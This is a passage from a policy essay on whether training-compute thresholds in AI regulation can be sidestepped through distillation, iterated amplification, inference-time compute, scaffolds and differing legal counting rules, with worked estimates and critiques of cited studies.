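| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

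The distilled model scored higher on every test than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably took less compute. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 rollouts per step. If the rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens, the run took about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as the distillation. If every rollout had reached the length limit, the run would have taken 20 times as much as the distillation.

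The comparison covers only one base model and one training recipe, and Khatri and colleagues found that the recipe can change how much reinforcement learning improves a model. A developer can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, but expects that doing so would improve them substantially.

Small models seem to benefit most from distillation. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on AIME in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model reached 22.3 per cent on AIME, while the distilled model of that size, which started from a newer base model, reached 55.5 per cent. But the gains are narrow, as the smallest distilled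 model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics and far below it on science and coding.

### Long traces and short answers

Much of a student's gain may come from learning to reason at length, which also means it takes more compute to train and use. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the quality of the teacher by using a single teacher with 235 billion parameters. They had it answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on either the short answers or the full reasoning traces, which were 5 to 20 times as long.

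Students trained on reasoning traces usually scored higher than students of the same size trained on short answers. On open-ended mathematical questions, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4, slightly above the 53.6 of a 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers. For the same training compute, however, a larger student trained on short answers usually did better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces while using a fifth of the compute. Traces justified the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters, and even there a mixture with 25 to 50 per cent traces gave most of the benefit.

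A developer who wanted the most capability from a fixed compute budget would therefore often not use long traces. But existing and proposed thresholds are high enough that a developer could train the larger model and use long traces too. The general training set had 1.3 million examples, and training the largest student on all of them would have taken 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP even if every trace had been 10,000 tokens long.

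### A student that beat its teacher

Synthetic data can also make up much of a model's pretraining. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters that was trained largely on such data, with GPT-4o as its teacher. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens in 50 types of dataset. It had a model turn good web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticise and revise its own drafts. Microsoft also collected questions and had a model answer each one several times. It dropped questions whose answers all agreed, as too easy, and questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, it took the most common answer as the correct one. It checked generated code by running it.

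Phi-4 scored 56.1 per cent on GPQA, against 50.6 for its teacher, GPT-4o, and 80.4 against 74.6 on the MATH benchmark. Its predecessor phi-3, which had the same size and almost the same design, had scored 31.2 and 44.6 on the same two tests. On SimpleQA, which tests little-known facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 per cent against GPT-4o's 39.4. A student can probably overtake its teacher on reasoning because it trains on answers kept after voting, revision and testing, which are better than the teacher's ordinary ones. But it has far fewer parameters in which to store facts.

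Phi-4 also shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what a regulator counts. Pretraining its 14 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion), just under the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed ban. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which would bring the total to about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. That estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Neither total includes the compute used to train GPT-4o.

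### How much of the teacher to charge to the student

A regulator could count all of a teacher's training compute toward its student's total. R1's smallest student would then count as a model of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's limit would prohibit it, although it does worse than GPT-4o on science and coding. The rule would also cover much more than deliberate distillation. To choose web pages for phi-4, Microsoft used small classifiers that had learned from about a million judgements by a language model. Web pages also increasingly contain model-written text. DeepSeek ran one of its reinforcement-learning tests on a model from August 2024 because that model predated OpenAI's o1 and so could not have picked up reasoning traces in its training data. If every such use of a model's output added that model's full training compute, almost every modern model would exceed any limit, however weak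 it was.

The limit is easy to evade if the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. Anyone with access to a large teacher, perhaps one trained before the limit took effect or in a country outside the agreement, can then train students that each stay within the limit. Two companies can also divide the work, with one generating the examples and the other training on them.

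The obvious compromises do not solve this. Counting only the compute the teacher uses to generate training data adds about 15 per cent to the run of R1's 32-billion-parameter student. This addition does not reflect what the student inherits, because a good teacher and a poor one of the same size use the same compute to write a token. Another option is to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. If six students each carried a sixth, the company could halve each student's share by making six more, without making any of them less capable. Any such formula allocates compute that has already been used, whereas the regulator wants to predict what the student can do.

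Applying any of these rules also requires knowing which other models' output a model was trained on, and companies dispute that. In January 2025, media outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train R1. According to Scientific American's article on the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on text from the web, including any AI-written text there. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot inspect it to settle the dispute.

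### Iterated distillation and amplification

If students always stayed below their teachers, distillation could spread existing capabilities but would not raise the highest level that any model had reached. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes a cycle that might raise it:

1. Start with a model, M0.
2. Amplify it by giving it far more compute for each question, so that it reasons at length and its answers improve.
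3. Distil the improved answers into a successor, M1, which learns to give them without the long reasoning. M1 can be a new model or a fine-tuned copy of M0.
4. Amplify M1 in the same way, distil the result into M2, and continue.

M1 does not have to be larger than M0 or cost more to run. Each round would turn compute used for reasoning into a lasting improvement in the weights.

The precedent is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Its network took a Go position as input and estimated a probability for each move and the chance that the player to move would win. The network started from random weights. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, and before every move it used the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. This search produced better moves than the network would have alone. Training then moved the network's move probabilities towards those from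 the search, and its estimates of who would win towards the actual results.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, the count in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the web edition of Ord's essay. At 25,000 games a round, that is about 1,160 rounds. With search, the final program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players reach the low 3,000s. Without search, the network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The network had learned to play well without search, but most of the program's advantage over people still depended on searching at every move.

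### What would keep the cycle going

Ord thinks it is not at all clear that this would work for language models. It would work only if extra reasoning keeps producing better answers, the developer can recognise them, and a successor of the same size can absorb them.

Go is unusually favourable on the second point, because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming come close, since a program can check a proof or run code. For an essay or a business plan, the developer has to rely on a judge that may be wrong, and the successor then learns the judge's mistakes. Ord allows that the cycle might produce superhuman ability in only some fields.

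Absorption may fail because the successor is too small. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because the common tasks use up its capacity. Ord lists rapidly growing parameter counts as one way the process could stall. Rounds might also take too long, or the engineering might take years.

The gain from amplification also has to persist from round to round. Suppose extra reasoning adds 10 points to a model's score in the first round, the successor keeps half of them, and each later round's gain is 80 per cent of the one before. The successors then gain 5 points, 4 points, 3.2 points and so on, and the total never exceeds 25 points, however many rounds the developer runs. The total can grow without limit only if the gains shrink much more slowly or not at all.

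DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes something close to a single round of this process. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned the original base model on filtered answers from the model that the first round had produced, which has the same number of parameters. The score rose from 30.4 to 33.2 per cent on hard LiveCodeBench problems and barely changed on medium ones, from 81.8 to 81.4. A successor can evidently match the model whose filtered answers it learned from, and perhaps exceed it slightly. But this successor still reasoned at length, while Ord's M1 would give the better answers directly. The training set also included some 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions, so the small gain may not come from the filtered answers alone.

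A working cycle would make the attribution problem much worse. Fine-tuning a model of R1's size on a dataset like DeepSeek's takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer could repeat this indefinitely without reaching a threshold of 10^23 FLOP if the regulator treats each successor as a separate run, but would reach it after about 50 rounds if the regulator adds them up. Counting only training would also miss most of the compute if the cycle resembled AlphaGo Zero, where search used more than 99 per cent of it. Ord adds that the EU AI Act would count inference inside the training process towards its threshold but requires oversight only once a company deploys the model, so a company could run many rounds in private.

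### Falling costs as indirect evidence

Outsiders cannot see whether any company is running such a cycle. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to help train o3, but gives no firmer evidence. In work for a MIRI fellowship, published in August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla instead examined whether the conditions for such a cycle exist.

He estimated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. He then tracked the cheapest model that reached each of a series of minimum scores. The median fall in cost was about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a batch of reasoning traces that cost $1 million would cost about $14,000 a year later. The figure is very sensitive to the method. Giving more weight to the more precisely estimated trends raises it to about 32,000-fold,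 mainly because o1, the first reasoning model, was so expensive. Excluding the minimum score that o1 distorts lowers it to 27-fold.

He also found that models are shrinking relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by a factor of 0.58 a year, while developers train them on more tokens to compensate. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which would suit a company that planned to generate large amounts of synthetic data. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the cycle are clearly in place but that the cycle is "not directly observable" in his data.

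Even that conclusion may be somewhat generous. Companies that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also build smaller models, and prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as the compute used. The 73-fold figure measures the cost of reaching a score that an earlier model had already reached. To go beyond the best existing model, a developer needs answers better than that model normally gives, and the cost of those answers may be falling much more slowly.

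## Buying capability with compute at the time of use

Distillation stores the benefit of long reasoning in a student model's weights. Users can also improve an existing model's results by giving it more computation for each task. The model's weights stay the same, so its training-compute total doesn't reflect the improvement. How much a model gains depends on the method, on whether there is a way to check its answers, and on how much the user will spend.

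### How extra compute improves an answer

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. A model writes each token based on the text before it, so it can build on steps it has already written down, notice a mistake and go back. A model with tools can also run a command, read the result and try something else. The work eventually fills the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, and software then has to replace the older part with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, which let models use up to 30 million tokens on a single task. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models.

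Longer reasoning stops helping when the model keeps arriving at the same answer. In these tests, software ended an attempt once the model had submitted three equivalent answers in a row. On the benchmarks for mathematics, medicine and software repair, 92 to 100 per cent of the unsolved attempts ended that way, and few reached their token limit.

A user can instead have the model attempt a problem many times and take the most common answer, which amounts to a vote. If the right answer comes up in 40 per cent of attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 10 per cent, a single attempt will usually be wrong, but a vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly be right. If one wrong answer comes up in 50 per cent of attempts, the same vote will almost certainly be wrong. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's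 most common answer is right. Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, so it helps little with essays or long programs.

The right answer does not have to be common if a checker can pick it out from many wrong ones. The checker can be a set of tests for code, a proof checker for mathematics or a second model.

Search applies a checker to unfinished work. A program proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and continues from the best. AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 Elo points this way. Search is harder to use with language models because few tasks have a reliable way to score a half-finished argument.

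Software can also run a team of agents, where one copy of a model divides up a task and other copies do the parts or criticise each other's work. This saves time and lets the team work on more text than fits in one context window. The approach helps less when each part depends on the one before. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

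### What a checker adds

A user with a perfect checker gets the full benefit of pass@k, because one right answer among k attempts is enough. For a single problem, the chance of success rises quickly with k and then flattens. Across problems of very different difficulty, the number solved keeps rising, because each increase in k makes harder problems solvable. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude.

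Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p is one in a thousand and f is 1 per cent, only 9 per cent of accepted answers are right. Reducing f to 0.01 per cent raises that to 91 per cent. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so past a certain point more attempts can't make up for a poor checker.

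McFadyen and colleagues tested how much feedback helps six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition they received a verdict of right or wrong after each submission, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, the gains were 16 and 13 points. The difference was smaller there probably in part because models can test their own code. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to success on the other three benchmarks.

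Even the gains without feedback are larger than an ordinary user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. But some users do get feedback. Someone trying to break into a computer, for example, usually finds out whether an attempt worked.

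They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on the medical benchmark. The gains on mathematics, software repair and command-line work were only 3 to 6 points, and they appeared only at total budgets of roughly 5 million tokens or more, because each attempt at a long task needs many tokens to make progress. Users normally have no automatic checker for the kinds of questions that showed the two large gains, so they would still have to work out which of the ten answers was best.

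### Ord's argument about deployed models

The case that this method undermines training-compute thresholds comes mainly from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Inference compute substitutes for training compute. Ord reads earlier work as showing that ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute.
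2. Users can increase inference compute by very large factors before it stops helping. Ord's example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.
3. A model below a threshold can therefore match one above it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27.

The numbers follow from a rule of thumb in the earlier version of the essay, published by Forethought. Under this rule, each order of magnitude of inference adds 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective training. Four orders of magnitude of inference then add 2.8, which takes the model from 10^24 to 10^26.8. Ord's full range of three to ten times gives a result between 10^26 and 10^28.

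Ord accepts that current techniques often reach plateaus that no amount of extra compute can overcome, and that getting past them takes substantial research. He also expects that the most capable systems will still be those trained with a lot of compute, and he does not conclude that regulators should abandon thresholds.

### The exchange rate between inference and training

The first premise has fairly little empirical support. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which predates reasoning models, examined five techniques: changing a model's size, tree search, pruning, repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. It estimated that one or two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could save about one order of magnitude of training compute.

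Later estimates often draw on that study. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute can save about two orders of magnitude of training compute. They say that performance then usually plateaus, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can save three to four of training compute. They take these rates from Villalobos and Atkinson, so their paper does not independently confirm the earlier estimates.

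Their baseline also makes the rates hard to apply. They put the most efficient inference compute for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at about 10^11 FLOP per request. At 2N FLOP per token, a model with 50 billion parameters uses that much to write a single token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would be three orders of magnitude above the baseline. Their worked example also miscounts the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude instead of four.

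Ruiloba Portilla made a new estimate from published benchmark runs by grouping models by training compute and number of tokens generated, then averaging the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens over the whole test, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. From this, he reports that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or a factor of 25. The 1.4 matches the inverse of Ord's 0.7, but it does not follow from the two token counts, which differ by a factor of only 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

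| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb, in Forethought | 10 times | 5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 10 times |
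| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 times | 10 times |

The difference between 1.2 and 1.4 is small compared with the other uncertainties. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so the two groups of models could differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 30. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If both groups had the most efficient size for their training compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would use about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the compute, so making up for less training would take less additional inference compute than either of his figures implies.

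These estimates support substituting inference compute for training compute over roughly one order of magnitude of training, but Ord's example needs three. If the same rate held across all three, inference would have to increase about 3,000-fold using Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, or 16,000-fold using his stated figure, so Ord's 10,000-fold is arithmetically reasonable. It is less clear whether a model can make use of that much inference compute.

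### Where the gains level off

Ruiloba Portilla finds diminishing returns from using more tokens on every benchmark he studied and in every half-year of releases. Past a certain number of tokens, scores stop rising and sometimes fall. Models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that a model's training compute limits how much inference can add, which weakens Ord's argument.

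His data can't establish a ceiling for any one model. Most points on his curves come from different models, so a curve may flatten because some weak models produce many tokens. The analysis covers four benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models. He also leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, the method that has shown steady gains over the widest range. The number of tokens at which the best score occurred rose over time on most of the benchmarks, so the limit moves as developers train new models.

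His comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day, is more direct. Epoch AI estimates that they took about 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would permit the smaller and prohibit the larger. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Each rate of gain is calculated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models use extra tokens better on harder tasks. If so, inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute when tasks are hard, and those are the tasks that matter most for safety. However, he also writes at one point in his conclusion that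 inference substitutes best on harder and longer tasks.

Ord's evidence for a very wide range has a similar weakness. The 10,000-fold difference is between o3 and o1-mini, which were trained separately. On the chart he uses, versions of o3 score from 76 to 88 per cent on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and versions of o1 score from 25 to 32. The largest jump, from 32 to 76, is between the two models, so it may be due to new training as well as extra inference.

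AISI's tests of long tasks give more support to Ord, because they increase the budget of a single model. McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at the budgets that evaluators usually allow with those at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
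| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. The gains in command-line work and software repair were small partly because budgets were already high. The plateau in medicine is clearer, since all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The team used one simple scaffold and calls its results a lower bound.

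### Cyber tests and the length of tasks

AISI finds the steadiest gains from inference compute in computer security. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security firm Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

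AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a change in time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons measured at the lower budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes 13 months, so the twentyfold larger budget lengthened the horizon by about as much as a year of progress in new models.

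The number of tokens a model needs also rises with the length of the task. AISI compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 security and software tasks, and found that token use grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. A small token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

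The time-horizon results are weaker evidence than they first appear that compute at the time of use can substitute for training compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending that rises because the model is doing a longer job from spending that rises relative to what a person would charge for the same job. A model that finishes a 14-hour task with 50 million tokens may just have had enough room to work, which a larger model would also need. In that case, its low-budget score understated what it could already do. With either kind of spending, the system can do more than its score at a small budget suggested, but only the second kind substitutes for a larger training run.

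### Open mathematical problems on a fixed budget

Mathematics is a good place to look for the limits of spending because proofs can be checked almost perfectly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or two problems.

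The official test allows one attempt per problem and 72 hours of work, so running one system on the whole set costs at most $20,400. Epoch AI reports that mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the problems by late October 2026, so at least some could be solved by methods that the $300 runs did not find. A perfect checker prevents wasted effort on false proofs, but it doesn't help when the model never produces the idea that a correct proof needs.

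### Can a smaller model catch a larger one?

Extra compute at the time of use can sometimes let a weaker model match a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, by repeatedly combining its own candidate solutions. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These examples show that extra inference compute can close a moderate gap on particular tests, but not that it can close a thousandfold gap in training compute across most tasks.

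In other results, weaker models gained little. On AISI's simulated network attack, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early within a budget of 100 million tokens, apparently because it could not get past some of the steps, while the later Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested also stopped improving first. But these comparisons are between generations of models, which differ in their reinforcement learning and data as well as their pretraining compute. A developer that kept pretraining small but improved the later stages might produce a small model that uses long budgets well.

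Capability gains from inference compute weaken a ban more than a reporting threshold. Larger models also improve with inference compute and usually stay ahead, so regulators can still use training compute to identify the leading models. But a permitted model may exceed the level of danger that a ban was meant to keep every system below. Ruiloba Portilla's finding that top performance still needs more training therefore supports a reporting threshold more than a ban.

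On current evidence, it seems realistic for compute at the time of use to provide a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute on tasks that suit long reasoning, and perhaps a hundred times where a good checker exists. Ord's thousandfold gain is possible in mathematics and coding if the older estimates hold up. For tasks such as medical advice, using more than a modest amount of compute may add close to nothing.

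### Scaffolds and tools

Extra tokens are more useful when the model has tools to work with. Goemans and colleagues use the term "systems gain" for improvements from tools, prompts and other software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. The debugger also served as a checker, because the model could use it to test a suspected flaw.

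Simple tools add less capability as models improve, because developers train the models to work without elaborate instructions or include the tools by default. Goemans and colleagues think complex systems can show the opposite pattern, in which a better base model makes a team of agents disproportionately more capable. They cite, as an example of misuse, a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in autumn 2025.

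A scaffold requires no training compute and may cost little to build. Once someone publishes the design, anyone with a suitable model can copy it. A model's capability can therefore rise after its developer has tested and released it, and neither the developer nor a regulator can anticipate every design. It is hard to measure how much a scaffold adds, because results usually combine a better scaffold with more tokens.

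### Who can afford it

A developer pays to train a model once, and every later user benefits, but inference costs money on every task. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Redwood Research adds that spending can rise only so far before the system stops being worth using.

Prices for a single task have been low so far. AISI's security runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost up to $20, and a few of the hardest approached $100. A user also pays for failures, so Irregular recommends dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, each success would take on average 40 million tokens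 in short runs and 167 million in long ones. Long runs are therefore worth paying for mainly on tasks that short runs never solve.

Whether extra inference is cheaper than more training depends on how many answers the model gives. As a rough calculation, if Ord's model at 10^24 FLOP has 50 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 times as much inference raises that to 10^18. A billion such answers take as much compute as training a model with 10^27 FLOP. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, the training run would cost about $700 million and each answer about 70 cents. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so an answer would probably cost several times more in practice.

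A company that serves the public could produce a billion answers quickly, so it would prefer the larger training run if the law allowed it. A government, a criminal group or a research team with a few thousand important problems would need far fewer answers. High spending per task therefore limits how many people can use a small model to match a larger one, but it gives little protection against a narrow use such as finding one serious software flaw. Ord makes the same point about anyone who steals a model's weights. Running the model for millions of customers would be expensive, but getting information for a chemical or biological weapon might take only a few costly answers.

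Long agentic tasks are much more expensive. If an ordinary run uses a million tokens, 10,000 times as many is ten billion, which would cost at least $700 per task. According to AISI, a recent model used a billion tokens to rebuild existing software in an Epoch AI test. It is unclear whether any current model could use ten times that many productively. The price will probably fall. Ruiloba Portilla found that costs fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year for a set of benchmarks. If the cost of long agentic tasks fell as fast, a $700 task would cost about $10 a year later.

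## Limits that try to count more than pretraining

Several laws count fine-tuning and other later training as well as pretraining. The European Union also counts some of the compute that developers use to generate training data. None of these laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. Researchers have proposed wider limits that would cover teacher models, long inference or capability itself.

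### What the laws count

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" training compute. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, this covers all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expand this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

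Under the guidelines, a developer counts:

- all computation that directly contributes to changes in the model's weights;
- the generation of synthetic data that is not public, including samples it throws away;
- the training of any earlier model whose weights it merges into the new one or uses as a starting point.

It may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is public;
- the training of a teacher used for distillation;
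- the training of reward models and other auxiliary models;
- tests, and experiments that help only because people learn from them.

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The guidelines do not mention rollouts, but the same reasoning should apply to those that a developer discards during reinforcement learning (RL). The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This exemption looks easier to abuse, since a developer could apparently exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing the dataset.

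Everything a company does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts counts as work on the same model. The compute from every round of fine-tuning is therefore added to the total, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed 10^25 FLOP or will pass it.

The rule is much looser for a company that modifies someone else's model. It takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The RL that produced R1-Zero took less than 4 per cent as much compute as pretraining,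 so a company could give another firm's base model the same training and use only about a ninth of the one-third allowance.

Some models could also cross the threshold without anyone having to report them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company's RL equals only 22 per cent of the original compute. This is below the one-third criterion, so the company would not count as the model's developer. That criterion is only indicative, however, and the Commission can still classify such a model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

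California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, that count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The text does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Developers of covered models must publish a report when they release one and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

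New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the New York bill, unlike SB 53, included a dollar threshold.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not define which operations counted as training. Epoch AI says its method adds pretraining and post-training compute together. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

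These thresholds only trigger duties, such as testing, reporting and securing the weights. A company that fulfils those duties may train as large a model as it likes. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP.

### One model, five totals

Consider an invented model. Its developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^23 for RL. Part of the training data comes from a larger teacher model, which took 10^26 FLOP to train and another 10^23 to write the data. People then run the finished model with 100 times the usual inference compute. The total depends on the rule:

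| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8 × 10^23 |
| Pretraining and RL, as in SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining, RL and private synthetic data, as in the EU guidelines | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining and RL, adjusted for inference | about 3 × 10^25 |
| All of the training and the generated data, plus the teacher's training | just over 10^26 |

The highest total is more than 120 times the lowest, even though the model and its use are the same in every row. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would permit the model only if it counted pretraining compute alone.

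### Adding up all training

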